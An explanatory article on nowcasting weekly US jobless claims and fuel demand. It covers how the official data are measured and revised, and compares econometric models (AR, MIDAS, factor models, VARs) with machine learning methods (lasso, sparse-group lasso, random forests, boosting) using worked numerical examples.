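# Nowcasting jobless claims, fuel demand and other economic series with machine learning: methods and track record

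## What is a nowcast, and how are jobless claims and fuel demand measured?

A nowcast is an estimate of an economic figure for the current period, made before the official number comes out. Economists make nowcasts because official statistics arrive late. The first figure for US gross domestic product, for example, appears about a month after the quarter ends. The US government publishes new claims for unemployment insurance and an estimate of fuel demand much sooner, about five days after the end of each week, so these two series are among the first official signs of a sudden change in the economy. They are also a hard test for machine learning, a family of methods that fit flexible models to large numbers of predictors (such as daily Google searches), because the weeks when people most want an early estimate tend to be the least like the past.

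The US Department of Labor counts jobless claims from Sunday to Saturday. It published the count for the week ending Saturday 21 March 2020 at 8:30 a.m. on Thursday 26 March.

| Estimate made | Name | Latest official week available |
|---|---|---|
| Before Sunday 15 March | Forecast | Week to 7 March, at best |
| Sunday 15 March to early Thursday 19 March | Nowcast | Week to 7 March |
| Later on Thursday 19 March to Saturday 21 March | Nowcast | Week to 14 March |
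| Sunday 22 March to early Thursday 26 March | Backcast | Week to 14 March |

A backcast estimates claims for a week that has ended but whose figure has not yet been published. The line between a forecast and a nowcast is a bit less clear. A model that uses only past claims predicts one week beyond its data, as a forecast does, but the previous week's figure arrives only on Thursday, when the current week is more than half over. For that reason Larson and Sinclair (2020), in *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19*, call all their Thursday estimates nowcasts. Borup, Rapach and Schütte (2021), in *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data*, estimated each week's claims repeatedly, from ten days before the release to one day before. For the week above, those estimates would start on Monday 16 March as nowcasts and end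 on Wednesday 25 March as backcasts.

### From a filing to a published number

Someone who loses a job files an initial claim with a state office, which decides whether that person qualifies for benefits. The weekly total of these applications, which the press calls "jobless claims", includes people whom the state later turns down. For the week ending 28 November 2026 the total was 181,000, the lowest since 1969 according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The four-week average was 194,000. Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026) shows that average mostly between 200,000 and 240,000 since 2022.

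The Department of Labor adds up the jobless claims that each state reports. According to the technical notes to the department's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020), states first report the claims they would have to pay, wherever the claimant lives. A week later they report claims by the claimant's state of residence, and the department revises the total. Usually that is the only revision until the yearly update of the seasonal factors.

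Revisions to weekly jobless claims are small in calm weeks. For example, the Department of Labor raised its figure for the week ending 14 March 2020 from 281,000 to 282,000. But it raised the figure for the week ending 28 March from 6,648,000 to 6,867,000, a revision about as large as a normal week's claims. State figures can be much further off. Utah first reported 1,314 claims for the week ending 21 March, then 19,690. Connecticut's first count for a week in May was 298,680, which Larson and Sinclair had to replace with the correct number, 30,000. A state-by-state model is therefore trained on much less accurate data than the national total would suggest.

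### The seasonal factors of 2020

Claims rise and fall with holidays, weather and school terms. To remove this pattern, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency within the department, computes a set of seasonal factors once a year. The department's Employment and Training Administration applies them to the raw counts as they come in. BLS's *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims* describes how the two agencies divide this work.

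When the pandemic began, the Department of Labor used multiplicative seasonal factors, meaning that it divided each raw count of jobless claims by a number fixed in advance. That number is about 0.87 for the last full week of March, when fewer people than average file. Because the factor was fixed, the adjustment grew in proportion to claims and became too large when they surged. According to the department's release of 2 April 2020, the adjustment raised the count for that week of 2019 from 183,775 to 211,000, adding about 27,000. In 2020, nearly the same factor raised it from 5,823,917 to 6,648,000, adding about 824,000. That addition was larger than the highest seasonally adjusted total for any week before the pandemic, which was 695,000 in October 1982.

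A multiplicative factor is based on the assumption that seasonal swings grow in proportion to the level of the series. This is reasonable when claims drift from 200,000 to 250,000, but makes little sense when states order restaurants to close and claims rise more than twentyfold in two weeks, because the usual late-March lull does not become twenty times deeper. The alternative, an additive factor, adds or subtracts a fixed number of claims whatever the level. BLS's *The Challenges of Seasonal Adjustment during the COVID-19 Pandemic* recommends additive factors after a large jump, when multiplicative ones can adjust by too much or too little.

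The Department of Labor announced the switch on 27 August 2020 and made it a week later, at first only for new weeks. In the Department of Labor's release of 3 September, adjusted claims fell by 130,000, from 1,011,000 to 881,000, while the raw count rose by 7,591. Most of the apparent improvement came from comparing a week under the new method with a week under the old one. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2021) for 1 April revised the adjusted values for the whole period, changing the August fall of 130,000 to a rise of 3,000. Borup and colleagues, writing in January 2021, had expected the older figures to stand.

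A data vintage is the data as they stood on a given date, before later revisions. For the first weeks of the pandemic the choice of vintage makes a large difference (adjusted claims):

| Week ending | First published | As of 3 September 2020 | As of 1 April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2020 | 3,283,000 | 3,307,000 | 2,923,000 |
| 28 March 2020 | 6,648,000 | 6,867,000 | 5,985,000 |
| 4 April 2020 | 6,606,000 | 6,615,000 | 6,149,000 |

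The revision even moves the peak from the last week of March to the first week of April. A researcher who downloads the revised series and tests a model on it is using figures that nobody had at the time. Larson and Sinclair avoided the problem by predicting the raw count as first published. Borup and colleagues predicted both the raw and the adjusted series.

BLS now uses additive seasonal factors for the weeks ending 21 March 2020 to 19 June 2021 and multiplicative factors before and after, because statistical tests favour the multiplicative form in normal times. In March 2024 it changed the type of model used to estimate the factors. It no longer revises the factors for the additive period.

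### Fuel demand as what leaves the terminals

Nobody counts the fuel that Americans burn in a week. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) instead infers it from what disappears from the "primary" supply chain: refineries, blending plants, pipelines, importers and large storage terminals. It calls the result product supplied:

product supplied = production + imports − exports − increase in stocks

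The calculation for gasoline also includes a small balancing item. EIA's *Understanding petroleum product supplied* (2024) shows the figures for 2023. Producers made 9.65 million barrels a day and importers brought in 118,000. From this, EIA subtracted 816,000 for exports, 3,000 for additions to stocks and 7,000 for the balancing item. Its total, calculated from unrounded figures, was 8.95 million barrels a day.

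The weekly number follows a tight calendar. EIA's week runs from Friday morning to Friday morning, so it does not line up with the week for jobless claims. Companies must report by 5 p.m. on Monday, and EIA publishes on Wednesday at 10:30. EIA (2022) put the weekly sample at about 1,200 respondents, out of more than 3,000 who report monthly. They are the largest ones, chosen to cover roughly 90 percent of the volume. To get from the sample to the country, EIA uses a ratio, which the notes to EIA's *Weekly Petroleum Status Report* (2026) define as

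W = (M_all / M_sample) × W_sample

Here W_sample is what the sampled companies report for the week, M_sample is what the same companies reported in the latest monthly survey, and M_all is the monthly total for all companies. If the sample made 90 percent of the gasoline in that month, EIA divides its weekly output by 0.9. The ratio is always some months old, which causes errors only if small and large companies start to behave differently. EIA can correct the ratio by hand, and cites the hurricanes of September 2005 as a case where the monthly data were a poor guide.

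Other parts of the weekly figure are estimates too, so nowcasters are trying to predict an official number that already includes a small amount of estimation. When a company fails to report, EIA uses a weighted average of that company's figures from recent weeks. Exports come from unedited customs records, and if those are missing, EIA uses the average of the previous four weeks.

The weekly figure is also noisy. An importer may report a cargo in one week and the terminal may report the matching rise in stocks in the next, which makes demand look too high and then too low. Gasoline supplied fell 7 percent, from 9.26 million barrels a day in the week ending 22 May 2026 to 8.59 million a week later. The four-week average, which EIA advises people to watch, fell 0.6 percent.

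EIA's monthly survey, which covers all companies, is more complete but takes much longer. Each month's figures come out two months later, so EIA publishes those for March on the last business day of May. An annual report each August contains the final corrections. EIA almost never revises the weekly numbers, so their accuracy has to be judged against the monthly ones. The two are usually within 2 percent of each other, which for gasoline is about 180,000 barrels a day, and from 2018 to June 2024 the differences averaged out to nearly zero. Not every petroleum series is this accurate. When EIA checked its weekly data for 2007, the average error was below 2 percent for only 22 of 62 major variables.

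None of these checks covers the gap between fuel supplied and fuel burned. Suppose drivers burn 100 barrels every day, and local wholesalers normally buy 100 from the big terminals and sell 100 to filling stations. Then prices jump, and the wholesalers expect them to fall back, so for a while they buy only 94 barrels a day and take the other 6 from their own storage. Drivers still burn 100, but product supplied is 94, so demand appears to fall 6 percent in the official series. When the wholesalers buy an extra 6 barrels a day to refill their tanks, product supplied is 106.

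Stock changes distort the measure only when they occur in stocks that EIA does not count each week. If a large terminal draws 6 barrels from its tanks, the formula already includes them, so production of 94 plus a stock draw of 6 makes 100. The weekly count leaves out storage at filling stations and at "bulk plants", wholesale depots that hold less than 50,000 barrels. The most recent study of these stocks that EIA cites, from 1989, put them at about 6.9 percent of distillate stocks (diesel and heating oil). That share is small, but a few weeks of hoarding or destocking can still distort the series, and this became a pressing concern in the oil shock of 2026.

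### How to score a nowcast

The simplest prediction is the naive forecast, which repeats the last published value. It is hard to beat when a series is stable. From mid-March to the end of 2019, adjusted claims usually changed by 10,000 or less from week to week. On 19 March 2020, the naive forecast for the current week was 281,000, three million below the first published figure.

To compare models over many weeks, economists usually take the root mean squared error (RMSE). They square each miss, average the squares and take the square root. Dividing a model's RMSE by that of a simpler model, the benchmark, gives the relative error, and a value below 1 means that the model did better. The benchmark may be the naive forecast or, as in the work of Borup and colleagues, an autoregressive (AR) model, a regression that predicts a series from its own past values. Here are four invented weeks, in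 thousands of claims, with 208 as the last value before they begin:

| Week | Official figure | Naive forecast | Naive miss | Model's nowcast | Model's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 208 | −12 | 214 | −6 |
| 2 | 216 | 220 | +4 | 224 | +8 |
| 3 | 252 | 216 | −36 | 224 | −28 |
| 4 | 240 | 252 | +12 | 244 | +4 |

The squared naive misses are 144, 16, 1,296 and 144. They average 400, so the naive RMSE is 20. The model's squared misses are 36, 64, 784 and 16. They average 225, so its RMSE is 15. The relative error is 15 / 20 = 0.75.

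Week 3 accounts for more than four fifths of both totals. Without it, the relative error would be 0.62, so one bad week can determine how accurate a model appears. The effect is far stronger with real claims. Borup and colleagues tested their models on roughly 290 weeks, from January 2015 to August 2020. In a test of that length, a single error of three million claims would produce an RMSE of about 176,000 even if every other estimate were perfect.

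A ratio of 0.75 over four weeks could also be luck. The usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test of whether the average difference between two models' squared errors is larger than chance would produce if the models were equally accurate.

All of this presumes an out-of-sample test, one on periods that the researcher did not use to fit the model. A model with enough coefficients can match almost any past data, so a close fit is little evidence that it will predict next week well. A strict test also uses the data as they stood when each estimate would have been made. Larson and Sinclair rebuilt the record from the weekly press releases, so that each estimate used only numbers available that Thursday morning.

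Even a strict test can mislead if its weeks are all similar. In a structural break, the relationships a model has learned change permanently, or for long enough that its old coefficients keep producing errors. An out-of-sample test that ends in February 2020 includes nothing like the break in March, so a low relative error in that test is evidence only of how the model performs in calm weeks.

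## How do standard econometric models nowcast?

The standard models that machine learning is compared against are mostly linear regressions. They predict a series from its own past, from more frequent data such as daily search volumes, or from a movement that many series share. Economists estimate the coefficients on past data and usually hold them fixed until the next estimation, so until then new data change only the model's inputs.

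### Autoregressive models

The simplest AR model uses one past value:

claims this week = c + φ × claims last week + error

Economists usually estimate c and φ by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors over past weeks. If the estimates are c = 44 and φ = 0.8, with claims in thousands, claims tend to return to an average of c / (1 − φ) = 220. The naive forecast is the special case where c = 0 and φ = 1.

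Early on a Thursday, before the Department of Labor's release, the latest official figure is for the week before last. If that figure is 216, the model predicts 44 + 0.8 × 216 = 216.8 for last week and 44 + 0.8 × 216.8 = 217.4 for the current week. If the release then puts last week's claims at 252, the nowcast for the current week becomes 44 + 0.8 × 252 = 245.6. Last week's claims are 35.2 higher than predicted, so the nowcast rises by 0.8 × 35.2 = 28.2.

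With these coefficients, the prediction for next week always lies between the latest figure and 220. The model can therefore predict how quickly a jump will fade, but not that claims will reach a new extreme. Economists often add more lags, such as claims two and three weeks ago. This makes the model more flexible, but it still uses only past values of the series.

Raw claims also have a yearly pattern, which a seasonal AR model can capture by starting from the same week of the previous year:

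claims this week = claims 52 weeks ago + c + φ × (claims last week − claims 53 weeks ago) + error

Suppose claims were 300 last week and 280 in the same week a year earlier, and claims were 330 in this week last year. With c = 0 and φ = 0.8, the prediction for this week is 330 + 0.8 × (300 − 280) = 346.

Fifty-two weeks are only 364 days, so a holiday sometimes falls 53 weeks after the previous year's. Thanksgiving did so in 2024, and the formula would have compared a holiday week with an ordinary one. A large shock also distorts the model's estimates a year later. In late March 2021, the model would have started from the 5.8 million raw claims of a year earlier, and the correction for the previous week would have removed only part of that.

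Both forms assume that the coefficients stay the same and that the effect of a shock fades at a constant rate. These assumptions reduce the amount of data needed, so a model with two or three coefficients can be reasonably accurate with only a few years of weekly figures.

### MIDAS: from seven days to one week

An AR model ignores everything that happens between releases. Daily data could fill the gap, but an ordinary regression needs all its variables at the same frequency. The usual fix is to average the seven days, which gives last Sunday as much influence as yesterday. Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov, in *The MIDAS Touch*, introduced mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regressions, which use the daily values directly and estimate how much each day should count:

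claims = β0 + β1 × (w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_7 x_7) + error

Here x_1 is the most recent day's value, x_7 is the value from six days earlier, and the weights w add up to 1. The model does not estimate seven separate weights. It takes them from a curve with two parameters, θ1 and θ2. Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006), in *MIDAS Regressions*, call one such curve the exponential Almon lag:

w_k = exp(θ1 k + θ2 k²) / (the sum of the same expression over all seven days)

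For example, let θ1 = 0.1 and θ2 = −0.05, and let x be an invented search index for "unemployment benefits" in a week when interest is rising:

| Day | k | exp(0.1k − 0.05k²) | Weight | Search index | Weight × index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 1 | 1.051 | 0.232 | 40 | 9.28 |
| Friday | 2 | 1.000 | 0.221 | 36 | 7.95 |
| Thursday | 3 | 0.861 | 0.190 | 30 | 5.70 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 0.670 | 0.148 | 24 | 3.55 |
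| Tuesday | 5 | 0.472 | 0.104 | 21 | 2.19 |
| Monday | 6 | 0.301 | 0.066 | 22 | 1.46 |
| Sunday | 7 | 0.174 | 0.038 | 20 | 0.77 |

The weighted index is 30.9. If β0 = 120 and β1 = 4, the prediction is 120 + 4 × 30.9 = 243.6, or about 244,000 claims. With a plain average of the seven days, which is 27.6, the prediction would be about 230,000.

The computer searches for the values of β0, β1, θ1 and θ2 that best fit past weeks. Setting both θs to zero gives equal weights, and other values make the weights fall slowly, fall quickly or rise and then fall. The model has four coefficients however many days it covers. This matters more when the gap between frequencies is large. Ghysels and colleagues point out that a monthly regression on six months of daily financial data would need 132 lag coefficients if each lag had its own.

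Many MIDAS models also include last week's claims as a predictor. Last week's claims depend on last week's searches, so those searches influence the prediction too. If the coefficient on last week's claims is 0.5, the search index from the previous Saturday gets an extra weight of 0.5 × 0.232 = 0.116, three times the weight of Sunday, even though Sunday is more recent. Ghysels and colleagues therefore advise using this form only when the daily data have a matching seasonal pattern.

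Economists update a MIDAS nowcast by moving the window forward as each day's data arrive. On Wednesday, the latest seven days run from the previous Thursday to Wednesday, and they relate to the current week's claims differently than a full Sunday-to-Saturday window does. Economists therefore usually fit a separate regression for each day on which they make an estimate.

### One coefficient for every day

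A smooth curve cannot represent some patterns. Suppose searches on Mondays are informative because people who lost their jobs on Friday look up how to file, while weekend searches are mostly noise. The best weights would then jump up and down within the week. Unrestricted MIDAS allows this by giving each day its own coefficient:

claims = β0 + β1 x_1 + β2 x_2 + … + β7 x_7 + error

Economists can estimate the unrestricted model by ordinary least squares, but it has eight coefficients instead of four. Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2012), in *U-MIDAS*, studied this trade-off with simulated data. They fitted the restricted and unrestricted models to 100 periods and tested them on the next 50, with 3, 12 or 60 readings of the predictor in each period, like the months, weeks or working days in a quarter. When the series were highly persistent, the unrestricted model's mean squared error was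 8 to 9 percent lower than the restricted model's with 3 readings, but 7 to 9 percent higher with 12 and 22 to 24 percent higher with 60.

The unrestricted model also did better than ordinary MIDAS with 3 readings when Foroni and colleagues generated the data from a smooth weight curve, which should favour ordinary MIDAS. They suggest this may be because the search for the best θs can run into numerical problems, which least squares avoids. They did not test seven readings, the number of days in a week, but ten years of weekly data contain about 520 periods, which makes eight coefficients much easier to estimate than in a sample of 100.

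Neither version works well with many predictors. Each extra search term adds three coefficients to ordinary MIDAS and seven to the unrestricted form, so a model with 50 terms would need 151 or 351 coefficients. With that many, the regression starts to fit chance patterns in the past data. Both versions also assume that a given rise in searches always means the same rise in claims. This fails if, for instance, news coverage leads people who still have jobs to search for unemployment benefits.

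### Dynamic factor models and the origin of economic nowcasting

Meteorologists used the word "nowcasting" long before economists did, as Giannone, Reichlin and colleagues note in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*. Central banks had long estimated current growth by combining judgement with "bridge equations", small regressions that link one or a few monthly series to quarterly GDP. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, gave them a formal method that could use about 200 monthly series and revise the estimate after every release. A first version, *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation*, came out as a Federal Reserve discussion paper in October 2005.

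A regression of GDP on 200 predictors would be hopeless, because there are only four GDP figures a year. But most economic series rise and fall together. A dynamic factor model treats them as driven by a few common factors that nobody observes directly. It consists of two equations:

x_t = μ + Λ F_t + ξ_t

F_t = A F_(t−1) + B u_t

In the upper equation, x_t is the list of all the series in month t, μ holds their averages and F_t holds the factors. The matrix Λ contains the "loadings", which determine how strongly each series moves with each factor, and ξ_t is the part of each series that is specific to it. The lower equation describes how the factors change from month to month. A determines how much of last month's value persists, and B u_t is the effect of new shocks. Giannone and colleagues used two factors and nowcast GDP growth with a regression on them that has three coefficients.

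The difficulty is what they call the "jagged edge" of the data. In the middle of a month, surveys for that month may already be out while industrial production is available only for the month before. Giannone and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first cut the data off at the last month for which every series is available and use this complete block to estimate the coefficients. Then they apply the Kalman filter, a procedure for tracking something unobserved through noisy measurements, to all the data, including the incomplete months. (Strictly, they use the Kalman smoother, which also revises the estimates for earlier months.)

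The filter starts with a prediction of the factor from the previous month and corrects it as data come in. If there is one factor and each series equals that factor plus noise, the correction is

change in the factor estimate = (actual − predicted) × P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the error in the current estimate of the factor and R is the variance of the noise in the series. When a figure is missing, the model sets R to infinity. The weight P / (P + R) is then zero and the estimate stays where it was, so nobody has to fill the gap with a guess.

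This invented example covers one month with two releases, payrolls and retail sales. Last month's factor was 1.25 and 80 percent of it persists, so the prediction for this month is 1.0, with P = 1. GDP growth, in percent, is 2 + 1.5 × the factor. The noise variance is 1 for payrolls and 4 for retail sales.

| Step | Predicted | Actual | Surprise | Weight | New factor estimate | GDP nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
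| Start of month | – | – | – | – | 1.0 | 3.50% |
| Payrolls | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 | 0.7 | 3.05% |
| Retail sales | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 4) = 0.11 | 0.6 | 2.90% |

The payroll figure halves P from 1 to 0.5 because the economist now knows more about the factor, so retail sales get a weight of only 0.11. If retail sales had come out before payrolls, their weight would have been 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20, but the nowcast after both releases would have been the same.

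A release therefore has more influence when it comes early. Giannone and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two identical blocks of data appear on different days and the later one adds nothing. In their tests on US data, the early business survey from the Philadelphia Fed had a large effect on the nowcast's accuracy, while industrial production, which arrives later, contributed little. Jobless claims are also released quickly, and they were one of the model's 15 blocks of data. But the model was monthly, so they entered it once a month rather than every Thursday.

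A factor model can use hundreds of predictors because each new series adds only its own loadings and noise variance, while the equation for GDP stays the same length. The method assumes that the part of each series not explained by the common factors is unrelated to those parts of the other series. Mild violations do little harm when there are many series, since the noise mostly averages out.

Its assumptions about stability are more restrictive. The loadings are constant, and the series must be stationary, meaning that their average and typical swings do not change over time. Economists usually convert the series to growth rates to achieve this. Because of these assumptions, at a given point in the release calendar, a model with a fixed set of coefficients has the same margin of error in a financial crisis as in a calm year.

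### The New York Fed's weekly nowcast

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (New York Fed) began publishing a factor-model nowcast of GDP growth in April 2016. It updates the nowcast as in the example above, but with many series. In a case from the New York Fed's *Just Released* (2016), the model had predicted that employers added 184,600 jobs in March 2016, and the official figure was 215,000. The surprise was 30.4 thousand jobs and the weight was 0.000098 per thousand jobs, so the nowcast rose by 30.4 × 0.000098 = 0.003 percentage points. When several figures come out together, each surprise is multiplied by its weight and the results are added to get the total revision, as Bańbura and Modugno (2010) showed in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets with arbitrary pattern*.

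The weights vary by series and by the quarter in question. These updates are from the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) of 8 November:

| Release (monthly change, September 2019) | Quarter nowcast | Predicted | Actual | Weight | Effect on GDP nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | Q4 2019 | 0.12% | −0.25% | 0.286 | −0.11 points |
| Retail sales | Q3 2019 | 0.12% | −0.25% | 0.091 | −0.03 points |
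| Durable goods inventories | Q4 2019 | 0.03% | 0.49% | −0.225 | −0.10 points |

The same retail figure had three times as much weight for the fourth quarter as for the third, even though it described September, which is in the third quarter. This is probably because the model already had a lot of data on the third quarter by mid-October and almost none on the fourth. A weight can also be negative. For example, a higher inventories figure than predicted lowered the nowcast.

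GDP is quarterly, so the model has to link it to monthly growth. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) treats first-quarter growth as a weighted average of monthly growth from November to March, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. January has the largest weight because a rise in that month lifts output in all three months of the quarter, while a rise in March lifts output in only one.

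The current version, which the New York Fed launched in September 2023 after a two-year suspension, has five factors. One affects every series, and the others cover surveys, the labour market, prices and the pandemic months of 2020. The bank updates the nowcast every Friday but re-estimates the coefficients only once a quarter. In 2026, the bank raised its estimate of first-quarter growth from 2.31 to 2.36 percent, according to Newsquawk's *NY Fed GDP Nowcast (Q1 2026)*.

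The 35 series that Almuzara and colleagues list include neither jobless claims nor fuel demand. A factor model predicts every series it contains, so it could nowcast either one, but an economist would have to build it around weekly or daily data.

### Mixed-frequency vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression (VAR) extends the AR model to several series, each of which depends on the past values of all of them:

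z_t = c + A_1 z_(t−1) + … + A_p z_(t−p) + e_t

Here z_t is the list of series and p is the number of lags. The mixed-frequency version runs at the frequency of the most frequent series and treats the others as having missing values. For example, a daily model of searches and jobless claims would include an unobserved number of claims for each day, and the seven daily numbers would have to sum to the official weekly count. The Kalman filter estimates the missing values, and a new release changes the nowcast by its surprise times a weight, as in a factor model.

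The model's advantage over MIDAS is that each series can help predict the others, so it can also predict searches from past claims. Its disadvantage is that the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of series. With 4 lags, 5 series need 100 coefficients besides the constants, and 20 series need 1,600. Economists therefore either keep these models small or use Bayesian methods that pull most of the coefficients towards zero. The standard form also assumes that all the coefficients are constant and that shocks die out over time, so a break in the behaviour of one series can distort the predictions for all the others.

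## How do machine learning models nowcast?

Machine learning models are meant for two situations that the standard models handle badly, one of which is having more predictors than observations. Borup and colleagues had 722 predictors (daily searches for 103 terms over seven days, plus one past value of claims) but only 520 weeks of claims for fitting their first models. Ordinary least squares fails because countless sets of 722 coefficients match those 520 weeks perfectly, and most would predict the next week badly. Quarterly series are even shorter. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, point out that 35 monthly series with a year of lags each need 420 coefficients, while US GDP since the Second World War has fewer than 300 quarterly values.

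The other situation is a nonlinear relationship. When Borup and colleagues fitted neural networks to data that included the pandemic, predicted raw claims rose more steeply when searches were already very high. They found little sign of this for seasonally adjusted claims.

Most of these methods look for the model that minimizes

misses on past data + penalty for complexity

The penalty limits how closely the model can follow chance patterns.

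### Lasso and elastic net

The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. It minimizes

(1 / 2T) × Σ (claims_t − predicted claims_t)² + λ × Σ |β_j|

where T is the number of weeks, β_j is the coefficient of predictor j and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With a large enough λ, every coefficient is zero.

The effect is easiest to see when the predictors are uncorrelated and standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The lasso then moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, coefficients of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.7, 0.2 and 0. Dropping the smallest one raises the first term of the formula by 0.05² / 2 = 0.00125 but lowers the penalty by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the total falls.

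Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes the squares of the coefficients instead. The square of a small number is tiny, so ridge regression saves almost nothing by removing a small coefficient and keeps them all. The elastic net mixes the two penalties:

λ × [δ × Σ |β_j| + (1 − δ) / 2 × Σ β_j²]

Borup and colleagues set δ to 0.5, halfway between ridge and lasso. For the three coefficients above, with λ = 0.1:

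| Method | Strong predictor | Medium predictor | Weak predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Ridge (δ = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.045 |
| Elastic net (δ = 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Lasso (δ = 1) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |

The elastic net is more useful than the lasso when predictors are nearly copies of each other, like searches for "file for unemployment" and "how to file for unemployment". Suppose two identical series have a combined effect of 0.8. The lasso penalty is the same whether one series gets the whole 0.8 or each gets 0.4, so the lasso may pick one arbitrarily. The elastic net also penalizes the sum of squares, which is 0.64 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so it divides the effect equally. When the series are not quite identical, dividing the effect also averages out some of the noise. Bayesian structural time series and PRISM, which *Forecasting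 unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* (2020) applies to jobless claims, also shrink or drop weak predictors.

A drawback of shrinkage is that it lowers the strong coefficients too. A model with a coefficient of 0.7 where the true one is 0.8 predicts only seven eighths of a rise in claims. The error is small in a calm week, but it reaches 375,000 when claims rise by three million.

### Sparse-group lasso: treating a predictor's lags as a unit

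The ordinary lasso treats Monday's and Tuesday's searches for the same term as unrelated predictors. In a monthly series, it may keep March and August and drop the months between, which rarely makes economic sense. Babii and colleagues made two changes to prevent this.

They first made each predictor's lag weights follow a smooth curve, as in MIDAS. They built the curve by adding up a few fixed shapes (a constant, a slope, a bend and so on) and estimating how much of each to use, instead of searching for the two parameters of an exponential curve. For a monthly series with 12 lags, they needed 4 coefficients instead of 12. The model is linear in these coefficients, so the computer can find the best fit reliably.

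They then put all the coefficients of one predictor in a group and used this penalty:

λ × [α × Σ |β_j| + (1 − α) × Σ (size of each group)]

The size of a group is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. With α = 1 the method is the ordinary lasso, and with α = 0 it is the group lasso, which keeps or drops all of a predictor's lags together. The sparse-group lasso lies in between, so it can drop whole predictors and also set single coefficients to zero within the groups it keeps.

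Grouping can keep a predictor whose influence is spread over several lags. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and standardized, λ is 0.1, and a series has three lags with coefficients of 0.09 each. The ordinary lasso drops all three because each coefficient is below λ. The group lasso uses the size of the whole group, √(3 × 0.09²) = 0.156, which is above λ, so it keeps the series and shrinks each coefficient to 0.032.

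Babii and colleagues tested the method on US GDP growth from 2002 to mid-2017, with 118 economic, financial and news series and only 60 quarters of data for each fit. One month before the end of the quarter, its error was 0.67 times that of an autoregressive (AR) model, which uses only last quarter's growth. On the same data, the ratio was 0.99 for an elastic net and 1.04 for a lasso, both with a separate coefficient for every lag. In simulations, a lasso with the smooth curves alone recovered the true lag weights much better than one without them, and grouping seemed to improve the estimates further.

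Another test compared the sparse-group lasso with the New York Fed's factor model, using only economic series that the bank's model includes. Two months before the end of the quarter, when few official figures were available, the relative errors were 0.74 for the sparse-group lasso and 0.95 for the factor model. By the end of the quarter, they were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.71.

### Regression trees, random forests and boosting

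A regression tree divides past weeks into groups and predicts the average outcome of the group to which a new week belongs. Here are six invented weeks:

| Search index | 20 | 22 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims (thousands) | 210 | 220 | 215 | 250 | 260 | 270 |

The computer tries every possible dividing line and adds up the squared differences between each week's claims and its group's average:

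| Dividing line between | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|
| No division | 3,288 |
| 20 and 22 | 2,380 |
| 22 and 25 | 1,769 |
| 25 and 40 | 250 |
| 40 and 45 | 1,019 |
| 45 and 60 | 2,020 |

The best line is at about 32.5, between 25 and 40. The tree predicts 215,000 claims when the index is below it and 260,000 when it is above. With more data, the computer would keep dividing the groups, perhaps by different predictors, until they reached a minimum size. The final groups are called leaves. A tree can represent thresholds and combinations, such as "searches matter only if claims also rose last week", without anyone specifying them in advance.

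A few different weeks in the data can move a single tree's first dividing line and change everything below it, so its predictions usually have a high variance, as *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) notes. A random forest reduces the variance by averaging many trees. The computer grows each tree on a random sample of the weeks and considers only a random subset of the predictors at each division. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) uses forests of 500 trees, in which each division considers a third of the predictors and each leaf holds at least three observations.

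If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / B]

With ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.314σ² for 50 trees and 0.301σ² for 500, so adding trees soon makes little difference. Lowering ρ to 0.2 reduces the variance to 0.202σ² with 500 trees. To lower ρ, each split considers only some of the predictors. Otherwise most trees would start with the same strong predictor and make similar errors.

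Boosting also combines many trees, but it grows them one after another, and each new tree predicts the errors that remain. In the example, boosting could start by predicting the overall average of 237.5 for every week. The average error is then −22.5 in the low-search group and +22.5 in the high-search group. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree adds a tenth of each correction, so the predictions become 235.25 and 239.75. The next tree moves them to about 233.2 and 241.8. After many rounds the model can follow detailed patterns, but with too many it starts to fit noise.

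### Why trees miss record highs

If the search index in the example jumped to 300, the tree would still predict 260,000 claims. Every prediction is an average of outcomes in the data used to fit the tree, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it has the same limit. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) gives an example from farming, in which a forest's RMSE for Iowa corn yields in 2015 was about 10 percent higher than an ordinary linear regression's.

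Goulet Coulombe and colleagues count boosted trees among the models with this limit. But boosting adds trees together, so its predictions can slightly exceed the past maximum when two predictors are both high for the first time. They still stop rising once each predictor is beyond its past range.

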